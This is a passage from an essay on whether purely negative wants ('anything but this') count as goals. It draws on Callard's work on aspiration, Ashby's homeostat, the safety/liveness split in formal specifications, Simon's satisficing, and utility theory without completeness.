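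Nobody seems to have founded iPLON to work on solar panels, so that goal was probably new. But throughout, the firm was looking for uses for distributed control. That aim, like the wish for an interesting holiday, ruled out some options and left many open. As the researchers say, a single case can't show how often firms find their goals this way.

Starbuck (1983) argues in *Organizations as Action Generators* that organisations mostly act without reflection, and then create problems, threats and opportunities to justify what they did. These justifications mix goals with values and expectations. If he is right, the goal an organisation announces after acting may have played no part in leading it to act, so we shouldn't put much weight on it.

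One could reply to March that an organisation trying things out already has a goal, which is to find out what it wants. This may be true of a company that runs a pilot project to decide whether it likes a line of business. It is doubtful for iPLON, which, as far as the case study shows, was looking for uses for its microchips. It acquired a new goal as a by-product of that search.

### Learning to care about something

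Agnes Callard is interested in people who try to change what they value, which a company that drifts into solar panels may never have done. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she distinguishes two ways of changing yourself on purpose, which she calls self-cultivation and aspiration.

Her example of self-cultivation is giving up vegetarianism. When she visited relatives in Hungary, she kept refusing the meat they had cooked and decided this made her a bad guest. She set out to eat meat and then to enjoy it. She already valued hospitality, so she could see in advance exactly what she would gain.

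Her example of aspiration is going to graduate school in Classics. If anyone had asked her what she hoped to get out of it, she would probably have said something vague about "a fulfilling life". She was trying to learn what was good about the work by translating thousands of pages and writing Greek prose in the style of Herodotus. She says she was trying to come to like Classics, rather than sampling it as you might a new flavour of ice cream.

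Following Samuel Scheffler, Callard holds that valuing something involves believing that it is good, responding to it emotionally, seeing it as a source of reasons to act, and thinking that these responses are warranted. Many people believe that opera is valuable without valuing it in this sense. An aspirant works towards the whole set of responses before having most of them. According to the abstract of her *Proleptic Reasons*, this work can't be a way of satisfying values that the person already has. So they couldn't reach the new value by reasoning from their present desires, however carefully they did it.

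Callard anticipates the reply that the value was there from the beginning in a weak form. She had some appreciation of Classics when she applied, and a critic could say that it explains what she did just as her love of hospitality explains the meat. She answers that this appreciation supported her only as a swamp supports someone standing in its mud. She admits that a metaphor won't convince the critic, and turns to university students. They go to university partly to learn what is worth wanting, whereas ideal shoppers would arrive knowing what they needed and check whether each course supplied it. Students also differ from small children, whose parents and teachers decide for them what they should come to value. She concludes that students are working towards values they can't yet fully see.

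The contrast with shopping is good, but it doesn't show that the students lack a goal. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, discusses two music students from Callard's book. One, whom he calls Brad, wants only a good grade. The other, Jane, wants one too, and may have to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would refuse any route to the grade that didn't help her appreciate music. Callard thinks Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, which combines what appeals to her now with what would move the person she is trying to become. Thomason, in *Aspiration*, quotes Callard as saying that such reasons reflect an "inchoate, anticipatory and indirect grasp" of the good in question.

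Katsafanas doesn't think Jane needs a special kind of reason. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it, because it got him outdoors and cleared his mind. As he became fitter, it hurt less, and he discovered new things to like about it, such as the sense of controlling his own fatigue. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though the reasons changed. Jane, too, can say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects care about it and she wants to know why. Her understanding is incomplete, but so is most people's understanding of what they are doing. Someone who argues with a friend about who was at fault may not see how much of the argument comes from jealousy, but they are still arguing intentionally.

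He seems to be right that Jane has a goal and can state it. She wants to appreciate music, and she refuses the easy grade, which shows that this desire affects her choices. But her goal leaves open what appreciating music will be like, and she can't yet judge very well whether she has achieved it. Callard says aspirants depend on other people's opinion of whether they are getting it right. Jane can rely on her teacher's judgement until she has her own. Someone who wanted to value a thing that nobody else valued would find this harder, and Katsafanas notes that Callard's examples never include such a person.

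### "To find out what I want"

Defenders of prior goals can also reply that anyone who acts without knowing what they want has the higher-order goal of finding out what they want or of acquiring new wants. L. A. Paul suggested something similar in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Having a child may change your preferences so much that you can't use your present ones to decide whether to have one, but you could rationally choose to if you had a preference for new preferences.

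Callard points out that this reason is "paradoxically promiscuous". It supports emigrating as much as having a child, since both would bring new preferences. It may explain why someone wanted a big change, but not why they went to an adoption agency rather than an embassy.

Higher-order goals do sometimes explain what people do. Suppose a student takes one course in each of five subjects. If her goal is to find out what she wants to study, we should expect her to pick subjects she knows little about, to stop sampling when she has learned enough, and to find it useful to learn that she hates chemistry. If she does none of these things, we have attributed the wrong goal to her. Wiegman required goal attributions to support predictions like these. The last prediction would have been false of Callard in graduate school, because she would have been disappointed to find out that she disliked Classics.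 "Come to love Classics" describes her goal better than "find out what I want".

Even where the reply works, it doesn't help the commenter much. The student can state her goal, so it isn't an example of a goal that exists before its owner can state it. And to say "find" is to assume that there is already something to find. If she has no preference among the subjects until she has tried them, her goal is to form a preference, and the subject she eventually chooses was not her goal when she began. Someone who appeals to the higher-order goal can still claim that every purposeful action has some goal, but must admit that the goal people eventually state may be new.

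It doesn't fit the person with the unexplained sadness either. Suppose the sadness lifted by itself halfway through rearranging the bedroom. They would probably be glad to stop looking for a cure, even though they would have learned nothing about what they wanted.

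## How can an agent act when all it knows is that the present state is bad?

The person rearranging the bedroom can stop when the sadness lifts, but until then the sadness gives them little idea what to try next. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby thought animals often start from a similar position. One of his examples is a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the fire, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, or crouch and stalk it. Later the kitten settles where it is neither too hot nor too cold. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked what kind of mechanism could improve its own behaviour like this, and described a machine he had built to show how.

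### The homeostat

Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one makes no difference to his survival, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 to 30, he will soon die. Ashby called quantities like blood pressure essential variables. An animal survives as long as its essential variables stay within certain limits.

His machine, the homeostat, has four units, each with a magnet that swings on a pivot. The angles of the magnets play the part of the essential variables. Each unit sends out a current that depends on how far its magnet is from the centre, and these currents push the other magnets one way or the other. A rotary switch on each unit sets the direction and strength of the pushes it receives. Each switch has 25 positions, whose values Ashby took from a table of random numbers, so the four switches have 390,625 combinations. The machine works like this:

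1. With some combinations, the pushes bring the magnets back to the centre whenever someone disturbs them. The switches then stay where they are.
2. With other combinations, each movement leads to a bigger one, and the magnets swing further and further out.
3. When a magnet is about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position, which has new random values.
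4. If the magnet is still out there two or three seconds later, the switch moves again. Once the magnet comes back, the switch stops.

In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed a connection by hand, so the unit drove its magnet outwards instead of back to the centre. The next switch position happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before a fourth brought the magnet back. In another test, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The switches moved until the magnets were stable. When he removed the fibre, the magnets became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

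Di Paolo (2006) describes this arrangement, which Ashby called ultrastability, as a double feedback. One loop runs between behaviour and surroundings, as in an ordinary thermostat. The other runs from the essential variables to the settings of the first loop, and changes those settings only when a variable goes out of bounds. Wiegman's thermostat has no second loop, so it could not recover if its heater were swapped for an air conditioner. Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If someone connects the ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary automatic pilot makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat would make the roll worse only until the roll reached the limit, and would then change its connections until the plane levelled out.

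The second loop's satisfaction condition is that every magnet is within its limits. The loop has no selection criterion, because the next switch position does not depend on what went wrong. This is about as close as a machine can come to acting only on the information that its present state is bad.

Such a system can still come to look as if it had a more positive goal. In more varied systems than the homeostat, a setting may be acceptable but leave a variable very close to its limit. Ashby pointed out that a small random knock will then push the variable over the limit and make the system change its setting again. Settings that keep the variable well inside its limits survive more knocks, so they gradually replace the others. An observer would see the system keep the variable near the middle of its range, although the system only ever changed its settings when the variable crossed a limit.

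### A pond animal and a rat

Ashby's first living example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube, attached by its foot. The zoologist Herbert Jennings released carmine grains into the water around it. At first *Stentor* carried on as normal. Then it bent to one side, and if the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of its tiny hairs to drive the water away. If that failed too, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. If there were still grains when it came out, it contracted again at once. After ten or fifteen minutes, it broke loose and swam off to make a new tube elsewhere.

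Jennings concluded that an organism keeps changing its behaviour while something is injuring it, and stops when it reaches a condition that relieves the injury, "provided such a condition exists". The proviso is needed because rejecting bad states doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. Ashby made the more general claim that isolated systems of a certain kind always go towards equilibrium. The web page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems can wander through nearly all the states open to them.

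*Stentor* resembles the homeostat less closely than Ashby suggested. It usually bends aside before it contracts, and contracting is more disruptive because it can't feed inside the tube. So evolution may have given it a rough criterion for choosing, which is to start with the least disruptive response. But its choices seem partly random. When Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena repeated the experiment with plastic beads in 2019, they found a similar order of responses, but *Stentor*'s choice between contracting again and letting go looked like a fair coin toss.

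Ashby also discussed an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, who put a rat in a box and gave it electric shocks through the floor. Pressing a pedal stopped the shocks. The rat jumped, ran, squealed, bit the floor and thrashed about until it happened to press the pedal. After about ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal. By then it had a way to choose what to do, like the person who takes aspirin for a headache.

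Castelfranchi would hesitate to say that the rat had acquired a goal. He distinguishes goals from a simpler mechanism, in which a condition triggers an action and an expectation of its result. The animal repeats the action because the relief it expects keeps following. With a true goal, the agent first compares the goal with the world, then looks for an action that would remove the mismatch. Going straight to the pedal fits either description. Knowing what the rat did when someone moved the pedal would help decide between them.

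### How much "not this" demands

Suppose a dial has 1,000 equally likely settings, and your only instruction is to spin again whenever the setting is bad. If a share p of the settings is acceptable, you will need 1/p spins on average. Ashby derived the same formula for his machine by adding up the chances of succeeding on the first try, the second try and so on.

In "Measuring Optimization Power" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, proposed a way to express how hard such a target is to hit. You take the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and calculate minus its logarithm to base 2. The answer is in bits, and each extra bit means that the share is half as large. If all the acceptable settings are equally good, the dial gives these figures:

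| Acceptable settings | Average number of spins | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1.001 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |

The instruction is the same in every case, but it rules out almost nothing when only one of the 1,000 settings is bad. When 999 are bad, "not a bad setting" picks out exactly one setting, just as "setting 417" would.

Whether an ungoal is too broad to be a goal therefore depends on what proportion of the states the person can reach are bad. Someone who hates their flat, in a city full of flats they would like, hardly needs anything more specific than "not this one". Someone with an illness that only one drug can cure also just wants to get out of their present state, but very few of the things they might try will do that. There are countless ways of being well, but this makes little difference if they can't reach most of them.

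Remembering failures helps less than one might expect. If you never returned to a setting you had already tried, you would need about 91 tries on average to find one of ten good settings, and about 500 to find a single good one. A better idea of where to look would help much more. The sad person thinks of phone calls and runs early, rather than choosing at random from everything a person can do, probably because these have helped people before. The next attempt may therefore be much more likely to work than in the dial example.

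### Getting everything right at once

The number of tries needed grows very quickly when several things have to be right at once. Suppose a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and a machine tries ten settings a second. It will find a setting that suits one environment in about a second, and one that suits three in about a minute and a half. Ashby correctly calculated that finding one that suits twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries.

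He then imagined a system of 1,000 variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any second, and compared three ways in which they could all become stable. His argument is sound, but two of his figures are wrong:

| How the variables become stable | Ashby's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, keeping each success | about 8 minutes | about 33 minutes |
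| Separately, all starting at once | about half a second | about 11 seconds |

For the variables that take turns, Ashby's formula divides 1,000 by one half, which gives 2,000 seconds, but he divided by two. For the variables that work separately, he gave roughly the time that one variable might take, but the system takes as long as the slowest of the thousand.

Ashby made a similar slip with car number plates. If you want to see ten cars in a row whose plates end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, you will have to wait for about ten billion cars. Ashby said about fifty cars would be enough if you could wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on. The right number is 100, which still supports his point.

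Keeping partial successes greatly reduces the number of tries needed. Stabilising 1,000 variables, each with an even chance of success per try, takes 1,000 bits whether they are stabilised all at once or one at a time. On average, stabilising them all at once takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries, while stabilising them one at a time and keeping each success takes only two tries per variable. *The trial-and-error method*, an article on cybernetics, calls this accumulation of successes a "ratchet effect". It adds that the variation need not be blind, because the method works with any process that explores enough possibilities.

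The ratchet works only if later changes don't undo earlier successes. Ashby's example is a learner driver who can just about keep the car straight but seems to head for the pavement whenever they change gear. The homeostat has the same problem. If it adapts to one environment and then to another, it has to adapt to the first all over again when that environment returns. Ashby therefore suggested that brains consist of many ultrastable parts that affect one another only some of the time.

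Something must also register each partial success. Ashby's 1,000 variables each become stable on their own, but a sad person may be able to tell only whether they still feel sad. Suppose their mood depends on sleep, food, work, company and exercise, and only one of ten options is right for each. If they could tell when each was right, they would need about 50 random tries in all. If their mood lifted only when all five were right, they would need about 100,000. Simon's architect avoided this by dividing the design of the house into smaller problems, such as the heating, each with its own test.

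Bad states that come in degrees are easier to escape. The psychologist Staddon describes maggots that crawl away from light by swinging their heads from side to side and comparing the brightness. Experimenters can fool them by turning on an overhead light whenever the head points one way and turning it off when it points the other. The maggots then crawl in the direction that was darker. Comparing brightness is enough to give them a direction without a destination. Similarly, if a walk makes someone slightly less sad, they have learned something about what to try next.

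Ashby thought that some of the homeostat's other failures made it a better model of a brain, because animals fail in the same ways. There may be no signal that anything is wrong. He cites a seven-year-old girl who couldn't feel pain, and whose mother found her leaning unconcernedly against a hot stove. Or the danger may come too suddenly for any correction, which is how traps work. The homeostat also has to wait between switch positions, because a good setting needs time to bring the magnets back, but waiting too long with a bad one can do serious damage. Similarly, the sad person could give up running too soon, after two days, or persist for a year with something useless.

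### Looking for anything new

In "Abandoning Objectives" (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used a different kind of "not this" to evolve programs that steered a simulated robot through a maze. An ordinary evolutionary search keeps the programs whose robots end up closest to the exit, so if the maze has dead ends near the exit, it favours robots that drive into them. Lehman and Stanley instead kept programs whose robots ended up far from where earlier robots had, whether or not this was nearer the exit. On their harder maze, this "novelty search" found a way out in 39 of 40 runs, compared with only three for the ordinary search.

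Novelty search is nearly the reverse of the homeostat. Its selection criterion, "unlike anything so far", determines which programs to keep but not when to stop. The experimenters supplied the satisfaction condition themselves by ending a run when a robot reached the exit. The maze's walls also limited the number of new places a robot could go. When the experimenters opened the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places outside the maze, and novelty search nearly always failed.

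Later researchers mostly combined novelty with some measure of quality. In "Robots that can adapt like animals" (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues used a simulation to collect thousands of different ways for a six-legged robot to walk, keeping the best of each kind. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried a few of these and was walking again within two minutes. The homeostat also tries alternatives after someone reverses a connection, but the robot had much better ones to try. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), which uses language models to propose changes to computer programs, also keeps a varied collection of programs and scores how well each one works.

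### Whether such a system has a goal

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed a definition of purpose that could cover machines. They counted behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks out a ship is a clear example. They were especially interested in purposeful behaviour that depends on negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour along the way.

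This definition suits pursuit better than escape. The torpedo ends up at the ship, but *Stentor* may end up anywhere free of carmine, so its final position is hardly in a definite correlation with anything.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition covers far too much, because we can interpret almost anything as heading for some final condition. If a clock happens to run down at midnight on New Year's Eve, it reaches a definite correlation in time with the start of the year, but stopping then isn't its purpose. Taylor also thought the definition left out purposes whose objects don't exist. Someone groping in the dark for matches that aren't there has a purpose, but can't be heading for any correlation with those matches.

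This second objection mostly doesn't apply to negative wants. The sad person wants to be rid of something that plainly exists, even if they haven't yet thought of anything to replace it.

Later theorists in this tradition stopped requiring a target object and looked instead for a pattern in the behaviour. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains this pattern in terms of plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. By these tests, the homeostat has the goal of keeping its magnets within their limits. It is more persistent than an automatic pilot, since it can recover from reversed connections. But Tugby's definitions refer to a "specific outcome", and someone could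 still object that "not this" is too broad to count as one.

The theory has more trouble with failure. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. If a goal is just whatever the behaviour reliably brings about, it is unclear why this cat is after a mouse and not a bird. One answer is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, but Tugby argues that the most obvious versions of this answer either face counterexamples or become empty. Tugby then considers whether goal-directedness is instead a real disposition of the system, like the fragility of glass. A homeostat with no workable setting would also fail forever, but its case is simpler. Its switches move whenever a magnet passes the limit, so we can tell which state it is moving away from without working out which state it would have settled in.

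Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, compares the philosopher Ernest Nagel's version of Tugby's kind of theory with a rival theory from the biologist Ernst Mayr. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved programme encodes an endpoint and the process stops on reaching it. He thought a bacterium's movement had the goal of reaching more oxygen. Negative feedback, in his view, only made such processes more precise. Nagel replied that the knee reflex also follows a programme, yet doesn't seem to have a goal. Nagel's own theory needed an extra condition to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The homeostat passes Nagel's tests of plasticity and persistence but fails Mayr's test because it has no evolved programme.

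Okasha points out that both men assumed they already knew which things had goals and were only looking for a definition to match. He doubts that goal-directedness is a natural kind (a category that exists in nature whether or not anyone finds it useful), partly because biologists don't use "goal-directed" as a technical term. If he is right, once we know how the homeostat works, there may be no further fact about whether it has a goal.

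Castelfranchi's distinction only partly fits the homeostat. The homeostat's relay compares a magnet's position with a limit and triggers a change when the magnet is too far out, which is how action towards a true goal begins. But the comparison does not help select a suitable change. The homeostat therefore has a goal in the broad sense, if we are willing to call it an agent, but not in the narrow sense.

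Alex Flint's "The Ground of Optimization" (2020) limits how broad a target can be. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and that keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A marble in a bowl qualifies, although Nagel wanted to exclude it. So does someone who spins the dial until the one good setting comes up. If 999 of the 1,000 settings are good, the same person following the same rule doesn't qualify, because almost every starting point is already in the target set.

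This keeps what was right in the complaint about breadth without excluding every negative want. But how small the target is depends on what we count. A working homeostat brings its magnets from a wide range of angles to a very small target, a single point. The target for its switch settings is much larger. In Ashby's test with a single unit, about half of the possible settings would have worked, so finding one took only about one bit of information.

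## How are agents with vague or incomplete objectives modelled?

Engineers replacing a piece of software often start with little more than complaints about the old one. Axel van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) describes how they turn these complaints into goals. They study the current system, write down its problems precisely, and negate each one. "Passengers can't find their platform" becomes "it is not the case that passengers can't find their platform", and the negated problems make up the first list of goals. The objector under Alicorn's post refused to turn problems into goals in this way.

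The engineers extend this initial list by asking why anyone wants each goal, which leads to more general goals, and how the system could achieve it, which leads to more specific ones. They stop when they can assign each specific goal to a single person, device or program.

### Four kinds of goal

To check goals by computer, engineers write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. ◊P means that P holds now or at some later time, and ¬P means that P doesn't hold. P W N means that P goes on holding unless N comes about. P ⇒ Q means that at every moment from now on, if P holds, so does Q. With these symbols, van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), define four types of goal. C is a current condition, T a target condition and N a new condition:

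| Goal | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve T | C ⇒ ◊T | Whenever C holds, T holds then or later |
| Cease T | C ⇒ ◊¬T | Whenever C holds, T is absent then or later |
| Maintain T | C ⇒ T W N | Whenever C holds, T goes on holding unless N comes about |
| Avoid T | C ⇒ ¬T W N | Whenever C holds, T stays absent unless N comes about |

An ambulance service that must send out an ambulance within three minutes of answering a call has an achieve goal with a deadline. Keeping a train's doors closed while it is moving is a maintain goal.

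Replacing T with ¬p in the achieve formula gives C ⇒ ◊¬p, the formula for ceasing p. So ceasing p is the same as achieving not-p, and avoiding p is the same as maintaining not-p. The logic has no separate category for an ungoal, so wanting to stop being sad is a goal in the same sense as wanting a sandwich.

Writing the want down also shows that "not sad" is ambiguous. With □ for "at every moment from now on", it could mean any of these:

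- ◊¬sad: the sadness lifts at least once, perhaps only for a minute.
- □(sad → ◊¬sad): whenever the person is sad, the sadness later lifts, though it may come back.
- ◊□¬sad: at some point the sadness lifts for good.

The second formula is the cease goal with "sad" as both C and T. It also fits what *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) describes as a reactive maintenance goal, in which an agent waits for things to go wrong and then fixes them. The homeostat did this by making random changes.

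None of the three formulas helps the sad person choose between a phone call and a run. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) shows how a program can act on complicated formulas by breaking them into simple achieve and maintain goals. To book a meeting, for instance, a program first gets it into everyone's diary and then keeps everyone available until it takes place. But the authors assume that the program already has a reliable way to meet each simple goal. The selection criterion therefore has to come from the agent's plans, because the formula supplies only a satisfaction condition.

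Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also think a formula isn't enough to make a goal. On their definition, a goal represents a course of events that the agent prefers and "has chosen to put effort into bringing about". By this test, people who dislike the fact that they will die but do nothing about it have no goal, and the sad person who goes for a run has one.

### Bad things and good things

Computer scientists also divide requirements into those that forbid something bad and those that demand something good. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this division exact in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs.

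A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run violates it, there is a definite point by which the bad thing has happened, and nothing afterwards can put it right. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. However a run has gone so far, it could still continue in a way that satisfies the property. More formally:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
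- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

Keeping the doors of a moving train closed is a safety property. Eventually not being sad is a liveness property, despite the "not", because sadness that has lasted any finite time could still end.

Negative wants can therefore concern either safety, as in wanting never to be sad, or liveness, as in wanting to stop being sad. An agent can often satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. For example, a train that never leaves the station satisfies the rule about its doors. Doing nothing satisfies a liveness property only if the good thing happens by itself.

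Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose someone wants to leave their job, but not before they have another. The safety property is that they are never out of work before they get the new job, and the liveness property is that they eventually get it.

To prove this, take any property P, and let S be the smallest safety property that contains it. S may contain runs that aren't in P. Let L be the set of all possible runs except those. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P.

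We still have to show that L is a liveness property. If it weren't, some finite beginning would have no continuation in L, so every run with that beginning would be one of the extras. Removing those runs from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, but S is the smallest such property.

Either the safety part or the liveness part can be trivial, because the set of all possible runs is both a safety property and a liveness property. So a negative want need not contain a hidden positive one. Alpern and Schneider also proved that, if there is more than one state, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. Splitting a requirement into one "never" and one "eventually" is therefore only one way to divide it.

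A practical drawback of liveness is that nobody can ever show that the sad person has failed. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde lists a target with no time limit as one reason an agent may be unable to take responsibility for a goal. A deadline removes this difficulty. "Not sad at some point within a month" is a safety property, because a month of unbroken sadness violates it. With a deadline, the sad person also knows when to give up on running and try something else.

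Engineers expect their first goals to be incomplete as well as vague. To find what is missing, they negate a goal and look for conditions that would make the negation true. Van Lamsweerde's example is the goal that a train stops when the signal is set to stop. An unresponsive driver could prevent this, so the engineers add the goal of regularly checking that the driver responds. Someone could use the same method to discover Alicorn's unspoken requirement that making a sandwich shouldn't destroy the Everglades.

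### Good enough

Some goals have no clear-cut test even after this work. Requirements engineers call them soft goals and use them mainly to compare designs. A design "satisfices" a soft goal if it meets the goal within acceptable limits. The word comes from Herbert Simon, who had worked out the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955).

Simon doubted that people could rank every possible outcome and find the action with the best prospects, as economic theory required. He proposed that they often just sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable. That price is their aspiration level, and they sell as soon as somebody offers at least that much.

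Simon argued that a rational seller could treat offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, even though $25,000 is better, because offers may arrive one at a time and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. Looking for something good enough can also save much work. He tried this on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best move. He had to examine fewer than 100 of the roughly 10²⁴ sequences of sixteen moves that the rules allowed.

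The aspiration level tends to rise during the search when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so the agent will usually accept something in the end. Simon noted that an agent can also respond to failure by considering more kinds of option. He called agents more persistent if they rely more on widening the search than on lowering the aspiration level.

He also worked out how a seller who knew the chances of every offer should set the level. On any day, it should equal what the seller would get on average by refusing today's offer and continuing optimally. Suppose there are three days left, the best offer each day is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must sell on the last day:

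1. On the last day, the seller will get $15,000 on average.
2. On the second day, they should therefore hold out for $15,000. Averaging over the possible offers, they can expect $16,000 from that point.
3. On the first day, they should therefore hold out for $16,000, which means accepting only $18,000.

A seller who doesn't know the chances can start with a high price, watch the offers, and gradually adjust the price. Simon thought people could do this without calculating probabilities.

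"Anything but this" works like an aspiration level set just above the present state. The level determines when the agent stops, and it also helps the agent choose an action if the agent can predict what its actions will lead to. Simon's rule is to look for a set of satisfactory outcomes, and then for an action that can lead only to outcomes in that set. He allowed for the extreme case in which, as far as the agent knows, any action might lead to any outcome. The agent then has to gather information, for example by trying something and experiencing what follows. The sad person's run fits this description well.

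Satisficing also complicates the test in which similar buyers see the same flats in different orders. Buyers who took the first flat that met standards fixed from the start would still choose different flats in different orders. So an effect of order isn't enough to show that the viewings helped form the goal. It would be better evidence if buyers began to refuse flats they would have accepted on the first day.

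Simon extended the idea to people who care about several things. Someone choosing a job can set minimum levels for salary, climate and prestige, and accept a job that meets all three. They don't have to decide how much prestige would make up for a lower salary.

### Preferences with gaps

Classical economic theory assumes that people can always make that decision. In Simon's words, it "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". The standard theory of choice under risk, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, requires preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. If preferences also meet a few other conditions, the agent chooses as if maximising the average value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

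Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that doesn't assume an agent can rank every pair of options. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, both as a description of people and as a standard for them. In his theory, a preferred option still gets a higher number, but an option with a higher number isn't necessarily preferred, because the agent may not rank the two at all. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated but holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

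A single function hides the gaps in someone's preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which appeared in a journal in 2004, use a set of functions instead. Suppose an agent is choosing between lotteries, which give each outcome x some probability. The agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q if and only if

Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every function u in the set U.

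If some functions give p the higher average and others give q the higher average, the agent has a gap between p and q. Dubra and colleagues proved that preferences satisfying the standard axioms apart from completeness have a representation of this kind. The result also requires a technical condition on the prizes, which any finite list of prizes meets. Their proof derives the functions from the preferences, so the agent need not have any functions in mind.

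### Leaving a bad job

Suppose someone hates their job. They judge jobs by how interesting the work is and how much free time it leaves, and have no view about how to trade one against the other. They score three jobs like this:

| Job | Interest | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| Present job | 1 | 1 |
| Newspaper | 7 | 4 |
| Library | 4 | 7 |

Both alternatives score higher than the present job in both columns, so the person prefers either of them to staying. The newspaper is more interesting and the library leaves more free time, so the person has no preference between those two. These preferences fit the pattern of "anything but this". The economists did not discuss this application of their theory to the dispute about goals.

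In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley proposed the rule that an agent in such cases leaves the status quo only if every function gives the alternative a higher value. He was thinking of people who can't settle on exact probabilities, so his functions differed in the probabilities they used. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) separates this "indecisiveness in beliefs" from "indecisiveness in tastes", and the job example illustrates the latter. The sad person may have both, because they don't know whether a run would help or what they would like to feel instead.

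Bewley's rule allows the person to leave for either job. If both are on offer, the rule doesn't determine which one to take, and the person could toss a coin. The toss has an average score of 5.5 in each column, so it also beats staying. Once the person works at the newspaper, that job becomes the status quo, and they turn down the library.

The rule also covers the commenter who would take "something, anything" else but not a job at McDonald's. If McDonald's scores 0 for interest and 3 for free time, a commenter who follows the rule stays put.

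A complete preference could also model "anything but this", using a single utility function that gives the present job 0 and every other job 1. The person would then be indifferent among the alternatives. Economists and philosophers distinguish gaps from indifference by slightly improving one option. If the newspaper raises its offer so that its scores become 7.5 and 4.5, someone who was indifferent between the two jobs, but likes a better offer, should now prefer the newspaper. Someone with a gap may still have no preference, because the library leaves more free time. Most people torn between two careers would probably not choose one because of a trivial pay rise, which suggests that they have gaps.

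The single function better fits someone who wants only to be out of their job, since they wouldn't care about the pay rise either. The set of functions fits people who care where they end up but can't rank the possibilities. These people are probably more common. The person in the example lacks a single target because they have two competing standards. The objector was thinking of someone with too little to guide their choices, although both people might choose the same things.

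### Keeping options open

Sometimes people can't rank options because they expect their tastes to change or become clearer. Simon remarked that an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. In a 1979 paper on the preference for flexibility, the economist David Kreps modelled such cases as choices between menus, which are sets of options from which the person will choose later.

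Someone who already knows their future tastes should value a menu only for its best item. If they know they will want the newspaper job, keeping the library offer open adds nothing. Now suppose they don't know whether they will come to care more about interest or free time. Kreps's formula gives a menu the sum, over all possible future tastes, of the score of the best item for each taste:

- Newspaper only: 7 + 4 = 11
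- Library only: 4 + 7 = 11
- Both: 7 + 7 = 14

The person should therefore be willing to give something up to keep both offers open. Kreps assumed that a person can rank all menus and that the ranking meets two main conditions. First, adding options never makes a menu worse. Second, if adding some options to a menu makes no difference, then adding them to any larger menu that contains the original makes no difference either. He proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as though they had a list of possible future tastes, even if they couldn't describe any of those tastes.

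This gives "keep my options open" a precise meaning, which helps those who wanted to attribute that goal to Cox's house owner. But it applies only to uncertainty that the person expects to resolve. Kreps's agent can rank every menu today and will know what to pick when the time comes, whereas the person with the two job offers may learn everything about both jobs and still be unable to rank them.

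### Trading down

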